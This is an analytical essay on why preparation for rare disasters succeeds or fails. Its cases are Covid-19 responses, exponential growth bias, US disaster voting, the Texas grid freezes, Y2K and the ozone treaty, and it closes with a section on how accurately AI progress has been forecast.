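South Korea handled MERS badly in 2015. The virus spread through hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. Afterwards the country added isolation beds, built a network of public and private laboratories, and changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had only four known Covid-19 cases, health officials asked companies to develop a test, and regulators approved the first one about a week later. In the United States, many laboratories could not get the government's test to work in February, and federal rules prevented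 most of them from using their own tests until the end of the month.

Taiwan had a SARS outbreak in 2003 and set up a permanent command centre for epidemics the next year. On 31 December 2019, its officials started boarding flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the Covid-19 outbreak began, to check passengers for symptoms. Taiwan recorded seven Covid-19 deaths in 2020.

Other countries make it possible to check whether experience was what mattered. The table gives approximate official figures.

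| Place | SARS and MERS cases before 2020 | Rank in the 2019 index | Covid-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 350 | Not ranked | Under 1 |
| South Korea | 190 | 9 | 20 |
| Canada | 250 | 5 | 400 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 35 | 5 |
| Japan | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Australia | 6 | 4 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | Under 10 | 2 | 1,100 |
| United States | 30 | 1 | 1,100 |

New Zealand, Australia and Japan had hardly any experience of either disease but kept deaths low. Canada had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia, yet its Covid-19 death rate was about 20 times South Korea's. Ontario bought about 55 million high-quality masks after SARS but let most of them expire without replacing them. Experience was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping deaths low, though Canada did better than Britain or the United States.

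Geography helped. Taiwan, New Zealand, Australia and Japan are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. But Britain is also an island, and when the pandemic began its government had no comprehensive way of comparing the costs and benefits of different border controls.

The earlier outbreaks seem to have helped Taiwan and South Korea mainly by leading their governments to put measures in place, such as laboratories, isolation beds and legal powers. Other countries could have copied these without suffering an outbreak first. Participants in Exercise Alice had considered South Korea's example four years before the pandemic. Experience may have mattered more in making the public willing to support such spending, wear masks and accept quarantine, and that willingness is harder to copy.

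### How straight-line thinking hides an epidemic

Suppose 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every three days. After 30 days it has doubled ten times, so there are 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 cases. Someone who expects every three days to add 100 cases, as the first three did, predicts 1,100. This mistake is an extreme case of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage.

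Most people fall somewhere between the two answers. The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff proposed a formula for this in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016). If a quantity grows at a rate i for n periods, a person expects it to multiply by:

(1 + αi)ⁿ + (1 − α)in

The number α measures how much of the compounding the person takes into account. When α is 1, the second term disappears and the answer is correct. When α is 0, the formula becomes the straight line 1 + in. In the example, i is 1, because cases grow by 100 percent in each three-day period, and n is 10.

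| α | Cases expected after 30 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 6,300 |
| 0.8 | 35,900 |
| 1 | 102,400 |

Even someone with an α of 0.8, who understands compounding fairly well, expects only about a third of the true number. Levy and Tasoff developed the formula to study saving and borrowing. They paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and estimated that about a third of the sample had an α of zero. A simple graph did not reduce the bias.

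The error becomes more serious when people judge an epidemic by its deaths. If 1 percent of infected people die, three weeks after infection, the first death suggests that about 100 people caught the virus three weeks earlier. If infections double every three days, they have since doubled seven times, to about 12,800. A minister who sees a single death may think there is still plenty of time.

Britain's recorded cases rose from about 115 on 5 March 2020 to nearly 48,000 on 5 April. Changes in testing affected both figures, so they are a poor measure of the true growth rate. Still, someone who saw only the March figure could easily have failed to imagine the April one.

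### Experiments on exponential growth

The psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria studied the error in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people a pollution index for five successive years and asked what it would be five years later. One series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In tests like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to participants did not improve their estimates, and people who dealt with growth processes in their daily lives were no more accurate.

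In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found a related error in household finances. They used an American survey that had asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 loan over twelve months, and what interest rate this implied. If someone answers $1,200, the true annual rate is about 35 percent, because the borrower pays back part of the loan every month and does not have the full $1,000 for the whole year. Many people would say 20 percent, and nearly everyone in the survey underestimated the rate. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, even among those with similar incomes and other characteristics. This is evidence that the bias affects real decisions, though misjudging a loan is not quite the same task as predicting an epidemic.

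Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast tested the bias on the pandemic in three US studies in late March 2020, reported in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020). In the first, participants described the growth in infections as much closer to a straight line than it was. In the other two, the researchers taught some participants how to avoid this mistake. These participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth, and more of them supported social distancing as a result. The researchers measured opinions shortly after the instruction, so the studies do not show whether people later changed their behaviour.

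How growth is described also affects how well people judge it. In a 2020 experiment by Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele, people made smaller errors when they received a doubling time instead of a daily growth rate. The typical participant correctly judged the benefit of slowing an epidemic when asked how much time it would gain, but greatly underestimated it when asked how many cases it would avoid. In the earlier example, slowing the epidemic so that cases double every six days avoids about 99,000 cases by day 30. People can much more easily see that the epidemic will take 60 days to reach a level it would otherwise have reached in 30.

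These results seem to conflict with Wagenaar and Sagaria's failed attempt to teach people about exponential growth. The difference may be that their participants had to work out the growth from a list of numbers, whereas anyone who knows the doubling time can double a number ten times with a pencil. If so, giving people a doubling time and a short calculation is more useful than warning them about exponential growth in general.

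### What the bias does not explain

The scientists who modelled the epidemic for the British government understood exponential growth but had difficulty measuring its speed. In mid-March 2020 they thought that cases were doubling every five or six days, but a week later they estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three or four days. If 100 cases double every six days, there are 3,200 after a month, compared with 102,400 if they double every three days. A correct calculation with the wrong doubling time can therefore be nearly as misleading as assuming linear growth.

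The experiments also tested members of the public rather than the officials and ministers who had to decide. Exponential growth bias probably helps to explain why a small number of cases did not seem alarming, but nobody has shown how much of the delay it caused. Hallett blamed a lack of both information and urgency in the early response when she summarised her second report in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *November newsletter* (2025). According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), she also found that the health department had given misleading assurances and that many people believed Britain was well prepared. Someone who accepted those assurances could have understood the growth correctly and still thought that the country would cope.

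The same report estimates that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, a reduction of nearly half, if Britain had gone into lockdown on 16 March or just afterwards instead of on 23 March. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow about fivefold in a week (2^(7/3) ≈ 5), so acting a week earlier might have prevented as much as four fifths of the deaths. The report's estimate is lower partly because people had already begun to avoid one another, and the government had advised them to do so on 16 March.

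That earlier change in behaviour also makes the estimate uncertain. In 2021 the statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from dates of death and argued that infections had probably started to fall before the lockdown. If he is right, imposing the lockdown a week earlier would have saved fewer lives than the Inquiry's figure.

### Whether governments could have known

Early in the outbreak, the evidence was ambiguous. In mid-January 2020 the WHO passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. On 20 January Chinese officials confirmed that it did, and ten days later the WHO declared an international emergency. Nobody yet knew what share of infected people would die or how many could spread the virus without symptoms. SARS had ended after about 8,000 cases, and the 2009 pandemic had turned out mild, so a sensible official could have expected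 another false alarm. Civil Service World reports that Hallett herself acknowledged the "unenviable choices" facing governments that at first lacked data.

Closing a country also did great harm. Britain's economy shrank by about a tenth in 2020, though some of that would have happened anyway because frightened customers would have stayed at home. Hallett lists other harms, including lost schooling, loneliness, domestic violence and patients who went without treatment. A government that closed the country for every suspicious outbreak would repeat this harm and soon lose the public's cooperation. If the danger never came, the harm would be obvious, as it was with the swine flu vaccination of 1976.

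This is a strong argument against a lockdown in early February, but not against cheaper steps such as ordering tests, counting masks, training contact tracers or working out how hospitals would be affected if cases doubled every three days. These steps might have reduced the need for harsher measures later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports Hallett's view that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do.

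Without such preparations, even a well-timed closure mainly delays the spread of the disease. Suppose a lockdown cuts the number of infectious people from 1,000 to 125, and everyone then returns to normal life. If that number again doubles every three days, it is back to 1,000 after nine days. South Korea could use the time it gained because it could test people, trace their contacts and isolate those who were infected. On 12 March 2020 Britain stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospital, largely because it did not have enough tests.

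## Why preparation is seldom rewarded, and when it happens anyway

Suppose a town has a 2 percent chance of a serious flood every year, and its mayor can spend $10 million on a flood wall that would prevent $150 million of damage when one comes. On average the wall saves $3 million a year, so it pays for itself in a little over three years. But the chance of a flood during the mayor's four-year term is only about 8 percent (1 − 0.98⁴). By the next election, voters will probably have paid for a wall that hasn't yet stopped a flood. Even if a flood comes and the wall holds, they won't see the damage it prevented.

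The cost of preparing falls on this year's budget, while the benefit comes later, often under different leaders, and is hard to see if the preparation works. Silicon Valley Bank paid its managers for high returns and deducted little for poor risk management, and Congress did not pay to refill the American stockpile of masks after 2009. Yet people sometimes prepare on a large scale. Organisations around the world fixed their computers before the year 2000, and governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer before the damage had hurt many people.

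### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward a president's party for spending on disasters. They combined county results for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and a database of damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. They counted payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris as relief, and flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning as preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 dollars, while natural disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year.

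Their main equation was, in simplified form:

vote share = county + year + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

The vote share is the share won by the president's party, and the spending figures are logarithms of dollars per person over the three years before the election. The county term removes lasting differences between places, such as a county's tendency to flood often and vote Republican. The year term removes the effects of nationwide changes, such as a recession. The regression therefore tests whether the president's party did unusually well in a county that had received an unusual amount of money.

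An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was close to zero.

Federal spending matched electoral incentives. For every dollar of relief, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election but 5 cents before the 2004 election. Most of the preparedness money before the 2004 election went to a new programme for fire departments that had more to do with terrorism than with natural disasters. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, but no more preparedness money.

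Healy and Malhotra then looked for reasons. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they started and finished within one presidential term, which counts against the explanation that projects take years and a later president gets the credit. Larger projects, which people should have noticed more easily, won no votes either. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, and relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris had no effect. Voters may therefore have cared more about whether the money went to individuals or public works than about whether the government acted before or after a disaster. The data cannot separate these explanations, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals.

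### How much a dollar of preparation saves

The same study contains a much-quoted estimate that $1 spent on preparedness saves about $15 of damage. Healy and Malhotra found that when a county's preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was 1 percent higher, its disaster damage in the current cycle was about 0.105 percent lower. Damage across the country averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 0.105 percent reduction comes to $49.4 million. One percent of the preparedness spending was $6.7 million, which gives a saving of $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle.

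A flood wall keeps working after that, though it wears out. With interest at 4 percent and wear at 6 percent a year, the saving in each four-year cycle is worth about two thirds as much as in the one before. The savings total about $15.

The standard error on the 0.105 percent is 0.042, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the saving in one cycle runs from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent. Even at the low end, preparedness saves more than it costs on average. But as Healy and Malhotra point out, a government that starts with its most urgent projects should expect the next dollar to save less than the average one.

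### Whether voters dislike prevention or do not hear of it

Voters may want prevention even when they do not reward it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

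The researchers then described a governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or refused to do so, and they described the same choice for relief. Spending more on prevention increased the share of people who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. The researchers also found eleven state referendums on disaster prevention. Voters approved nine of them, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of similar referendums on all subjects. About eight of the eleven would have passed at the 75 percent rate, so the result shows only that prevention is no less popular than other causes.

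These results conflict with the election data less than they seem to. Everyone in the survey learned what the governor had done, but few real voters could say how much their county received for flood control. Gilens and colleagues suggest lack of information as one possible explanation and cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports another study that traced opposition to a lack of information rather than a lack of experience with disasters.

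The survey also defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending works, but voters may doubt that it will. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, tested this in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. He asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood, and varied what the candidates had tried to do and whether it had succeeded. People gave more credit for attempts at relief than for attempts at preparedness. But they valued preparedness that had reduced the damage about as much as relief that had reached flood victims. They also became more willing to reward attempts at preparedness after seeing several succeed.

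Evidence from other real elections is mostly consistent with Healy and Malhotra's findings. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who stood for re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans limited disasters' damage to municipal budgets, but voters did not reward the mayors for them. Relief, however, can win lasting gratitude. After the German government helped victims of the Elbe floods in 2002, the governing party gained 7 percentage points in the affected areas and kept a quarter of that gain in 2005, according to PoliSciData's *Voter Gratitude Persists*.

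Short goes further than the evidence in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) by telling officials that they are wrong to expect no reward for prevention. Politicians who want credit for prevention probably have to advertise it and show that it has worked. The federal government tried something like this in the late 1990s with Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants to prepare together with local businesses. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because the chosen counties may have differed in other ways.

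For a while after a disaster, it is easier to win support for prevention. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, with supporters citing Katrina on the ballot paper. The effect may fade quickly. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees and expected to finish in 1978. It moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina hit.

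### Texas, 2011 and 2021

In early February 2011, a cold spell froze instruments, water pipes and valves at power stations across Texas. About a third of the generating capacity on the state's main grid was unavailable at one point, according to Mondaq (2011), a website of law-firm articles. Operators imposed rolling blackouts to keep demand from exceeding supply. At the peak of the outages, 1.3 million customers in Texas and neighbouring states had no power, according to *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the continent's power grids.

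That August, NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) published a joint report recommending that owners winterise their plants, mostly by insulating pipes, heating exposed instruments, putting up windbreaks and checking the equipment every autumn. Texas power stations had failed in the same way in December 1989, and the state's utility commission had recommended much the same measures. Owners did not have to follow them, and many gradually stopped doing so. Many of the plants that had failed in 1989 failed again in 2011. In a letter to regional reliability bodies that November, FERC (2011) wrote that the new recommendations, "if implemented", could do a great deal to prevent another such event.

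They too remained voluntary. FERC can approve reliability rules or order NERC to draft them, but it cannot write them itself, and the power industry votes on NERC's drafts. NERC considered a mandatory cold-weather standard but issued a guideline instead. A 2011 Texas law had the state commission review power plants' emergency plans but did not require owners to make improvements.

Texas relied on prices to encourage power plant owners to prepare for winter. Its electricity market paid them for the power they sold and not for keeping plants ready, but in a shortage the price could rise to $9,000 per megawatt-hour. A 500-megawatt plant that ran for three days at that price would take in $324 million, far more than winterising costs. The incentive is weaker than it looks because the reward comes only in rare winters, and only if other plants fail. If everyone has winterised, there is no shortage.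 An owner also cannot be sure of getting fuel when gas wells and pipelines freeze, and does not have to pay for the harm to families whose heating stops.

In February 2021, Texas had a longer and more widespread freeze. An average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two consecutive days, equal to nearly half of the grid's highest winter demand, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). Blackouts in Texas affected over 4.5 million people and lasted up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. The state counted 246 deaths, most from hypothermia, but some statistical estimates are several times higher. Estimates of the economic loss range from $80 billion to $130 billion. Some power companies also lost money because they failed to deliver. Vistra, one of the largest in the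 state, put its loss at about $1.6 billion.

The main causes were frozen equipment and a shortage of natural gas. Utility Dive (2021) reported that cold weather had endangered power supplies in parts of the country in 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2021. FERC's chairman, Richard Glick, said that the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on" (Daily Energy Insider, *FERC, NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages*). Some owners had winterised their equipment, but too few to keep the grid running.

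Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated afterwards that winterising the gas-fired plants whose equipment had failed would cost at most about $100 million. Suppose this would have prevented only 1 percent of an $80 billion loss, or $800 million. Winterising would have been worth doing if the chance of such a freeze during the equipment's life was above 12.5 percent (100/800). Texas had already had serious freezes in 1989 and 2011.

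In June 2021 the governor signed a law that requires power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In its first rules under the law, the commission ordered plant owners to take measures that a consultant had recommended to it in 2012. The grid operator now sends inspectors to the plants. The 2021 federal report made 28 recommendations. According to Mondaq, one of the most important would let owners recover the cost of winterising, which would address part of the incentive problem. Mandatory federal standards for cold weather began taking effect in 2023.

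Texas came through the freezes of December 2022, January 2024 and February 2025 without ordering blackouts, although winter demand broke records. In the December 2022 freeze, utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas had to cut power to some customers. This suggests that the new rules helped, but all three freezes were milder or shorter in Texas than the one in 2021, and the state had since added many batteries and solar farms.

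### The year 2000 computer problem

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored the year as two digits to save expensive memory. A pension system might calculate the age of someone born in 1940 as 98 − 40 = 58 in 1998, but as 00 − 40 = −40 in 2000. Other programs would sort new records before old ones or reject a valid date. The fault sometimes appeared before 2000. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his cash registers because the registers crashed when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000.

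The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned of the problem in the 1970s, but few organisations outside finance and government did much until the mid-1990s. They then had to list their programs, find all the code that handled dates, correct it and test it. Some expanded the year to four digits. Others used a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program might treat 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. Windowing only postpones the fault, but for long enough to replace most systems.

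Nobody could postpone the year 2000, and a manager who started work in 1997 could expect to still be in the job when it came. A company would itself suffer if its payroll failed. American regulators required listed companies to tell investors how their repairs were going, and examined banks one by one. Congressman Stephen Horn published letter grades for government agencies. Large companies demanded proof from their suppliers that they were ready. A 1998 law made it safer for companies to share what they had learned, because it limited how far others could use those statements against them in court.

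Estimates of the worldwide cost of fixing the Y2K bug run from about $300 billion to $600 billion. The United States spent around $100 billion, of which the federal government spent more than $8 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but there were some failures. American intelligence lost the use of some satellite data for a few days. In northern England, a computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

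Critics soon asked whether the money had been wasted. Countries such as Italy and Russia had started late and spent much less, yet they also had few problems. Many small businesses had done nothing. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that organisations should have repaired the most important systems and fixed the others only if they failed.

Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that spent little depended less on old computers, and that everyone benefited when software companies fixed their products. Late starters could also copy methods that others had paid to develop. These are good reasons to expect low spending to do less harm in Italy than in the United States, but they explain less well why American small businesses that waited did so well. The evidence suggests that the last part of the spending achieved little, which fits Healy and Malhotra's point about average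 and marginal savings. It does not show that banks or telephone companies could have safely ignored the fault, because almost none of them did.

Nobody can repeat the date without the repairs to see what would have happened, so some people remember the episode as a false alarm and others as a success, based on the same uneventful morning.

### The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable and non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. There sunlight splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

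Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

Nobody had yet measured the ozone loss that the theory predicted, but the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned CFCs from most spray cans in the late 1970s, when substitutes were easy to find. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, called the theory speculative. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that its products endangered health by damaging the ozone layer, but it did not say what evidence would count.

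In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. No model had predicted such a large loss. Governments had agreed in Vienna two months earlier to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer, but had not yet committed to cutting the chemicals that deplete it.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later insisted that the hole had not driven the talks. It probably still influenced politicians and voters at home. Conclusive measurements of the cause came soon after the signing, and later agreements turned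 the cuts into a complete ban, which took effect in industrial countries in 1996.

Industry's role is still in dispute. American producers dropped their opposition to international limits in 1986. One explanation is that they feared strict American rules that would not bind their foreign competitors. Another is that DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes. The company had cut back its research on them around 1980 because nobody would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal, and it said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Substitutes helped the treaty succeed, but for many uses they became available only because governments had already promised to restrict CFCs. DuPont resisted a full phase-out until March 1988, when it changed its position within days of a new scientific review.

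The United States also had good reason to act even if other countries did not. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports an official estimate that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Had the United States cut its own CFCs and no other country followed, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. The benefit estimates depend heavily on the value the government put on future lives, but even the smaller one is more than sixty times the cost.

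The treaty's designers gave reluctant countries reasons to join and comply. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. According to a United Nations assessment published in 2023, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

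### Which conditions seem to matter

Five conditions might make preparation more likely: a fixed date, a known remedy, only a few parties who have to act, compliance that others can check, and a recent disaster. The table applies them to American spending on natural disasters, the Texas grid between 2011 and 2021, the year 2000 problem and the ozone layer.

| Condition | Natural disasters | Texas grid, 2011–2021 | Year 2000 problem | Ozone layer |
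|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | No | No | Yes | No |
| Known remedy | Often | Yes | Yes | Only for some uses in 1987 |
| Few parties who must act | No | No: hundreds of plants and thousands of wells | No: nearly every large organisation | Yes: a small number of producers |
| Compliance easy to check | Partly | Yes, but no one had to comply | Partly, by testing | Yes |
| Recent disaster | Sometimes | Yes | No | No, but an alarming discovery |
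| Adequate preparation | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No condition in the table was enough on its own. Texas had a known remedy, a recent disaster and equipment that any inspector could check, and still failed. Success also did not always require a fixed date or a small number of parties. The ozone treaty had no natural deadline, and the year 2000 repairs involved millions of people. A fixed date probably helps a great deal, because it makes it harder to argue that the work can wait another year, but such dates are very rare, and earthquakes, pandemics and rises in interest rates do not have them.

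A recent disaster gives officials a chance to prepare for the next one, but they can easily waste it. After MERS, South Korea built laboratories and changed its laws. Ontario bought masks after SARS but let them expire. In Texas, the 2011 freeze led to a good federal report, but the 2021 freeze led to a state law with fines and inspections, which will still apply after people have forgotten the freeze.

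That points to a condition missing from the table: the people who had to act faced a clear penalty if they did not. Companies with faulty computers expected to lose their own business on a known date, and chemical producers expected bans and lost markets. Texas plant owners risked losing money only in a rare freeze, and a president who neglected flood control risked hardly anything. This condition fits all four outcomes, the voting studies, and the way Silicon Valley Bank paid its managers.

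But it is easy to find a condition that fits four cases when one already knows how they turned out. If someone chose each "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, any one condition would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes, and the chance that at least one of six conditions did so would be about 32 percent (1 − (15/16)⁶). The entries also involve judgement. One could argue that the ozone hole was a recent disaster, or that CFC producers had no known remedy for refrigerators in 1987. And people remember these cases because they ended so clearly, while a town that reinforced its bridge in time is unlikely to appear in any list.

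The change within Texas is better evidence than the comparison between cases, because the climate, the technology and most of the plants stayed the same. After the freezes of 1989 and 2011, officials recommended winterising the plants, but many owners did not do it. After the 2021 freeze, the state required it and sent inspectors, and the plants performed better in later freezes. But the 2021 disaster was larger than the earlier ones and may have persuaded some owners to act without a law, and no freeze since then has been as severe.

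## How well AI progress has been forecast, and how far people believe the forecasts

Most forecasters correctly expected AI systems to keep improving, but many underestimated how soon they would pass difficult tests. Forecasters' dates for the arrival of advanced AI range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century and beyond. Researchers have measured the speed of progress fairly well, although the best-known measurement no longer works properly for the newest systems.

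AI's effects have been hardest to forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. He was broadly right about the technology, since programs did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but almost ten years later American hospitals were short of radiologists.

### Tests that AI systems passed early

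The clearest record comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which researchers score AI systems. In August 2021, paid forecasters commissioned by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted how well the best systems would score by June 2022. They expected 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best system scored 50.3 percent (*AI Forecasting: One Year In*, 2022). On a broad test of academic knowledge, they expected 57 percent and the best system scored 67.5 percent. Progress was slower than they predicted on robustness, which here means making image-recognition systems harder to fool.

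In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament of 172 questions with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. One question was whether AI systems would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the AI experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Among 172 questions, a few outcomes with a 2 percent chance should occur, but the AI experts' estimate was nearly four times as high, which is some reason to trust general forecasting skill less on this subject.

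The institute's current panel seems to have made the same mistake. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Exponential growth bias may partly explain this, though nobody has tested for it on the panel.

Forecasters can also go wrong by extending a badly measured trend. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems was doubling every 3.4 months. Some readers calculated that at this rate a single training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, and concluded that progress would have to stall before then. According to later estimates, computing power was doubling every 6 to 10 months, so costs rose much more slowly. Developers also got more improvement from each increase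 in computing power than people had expected from earlier research.

### A forecast that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. One of its near-term predictions was that AI systems would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025. The best published scores that August were about 75 percent.

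Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the broader descriptions were on track. In the scenario, AI systems outperform the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, this would take about 35 months and happen in March 2028, only a year later. This assumes a constant pace, whereas the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

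Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, still expects rapid progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reports slightly earlier dates than before and somewhat more confidence in them.

### How METR measures the speed of progress

METR, a research organisation in California that tests AI systems, measures progress by the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, or estimates how long they would need. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

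chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
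|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

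The January data give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates put the recent doubling time closer to four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for METR's horizon at an 80 percent success rate.

The choice of doubling time shifts a short-range forecast by about a year. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it would take 3.4 doublings to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That would happen in January 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, around the end of April 2027 with four months, and in January 2028 with 196 days.

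Forecasts also start from uncertain measurements. METR stated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Few of the tasks take people that long, and a model that completes nearly all the tasks fails too rarely to show where its limit lies. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR needs longer tasks to improve its measurements, and someone may have to spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

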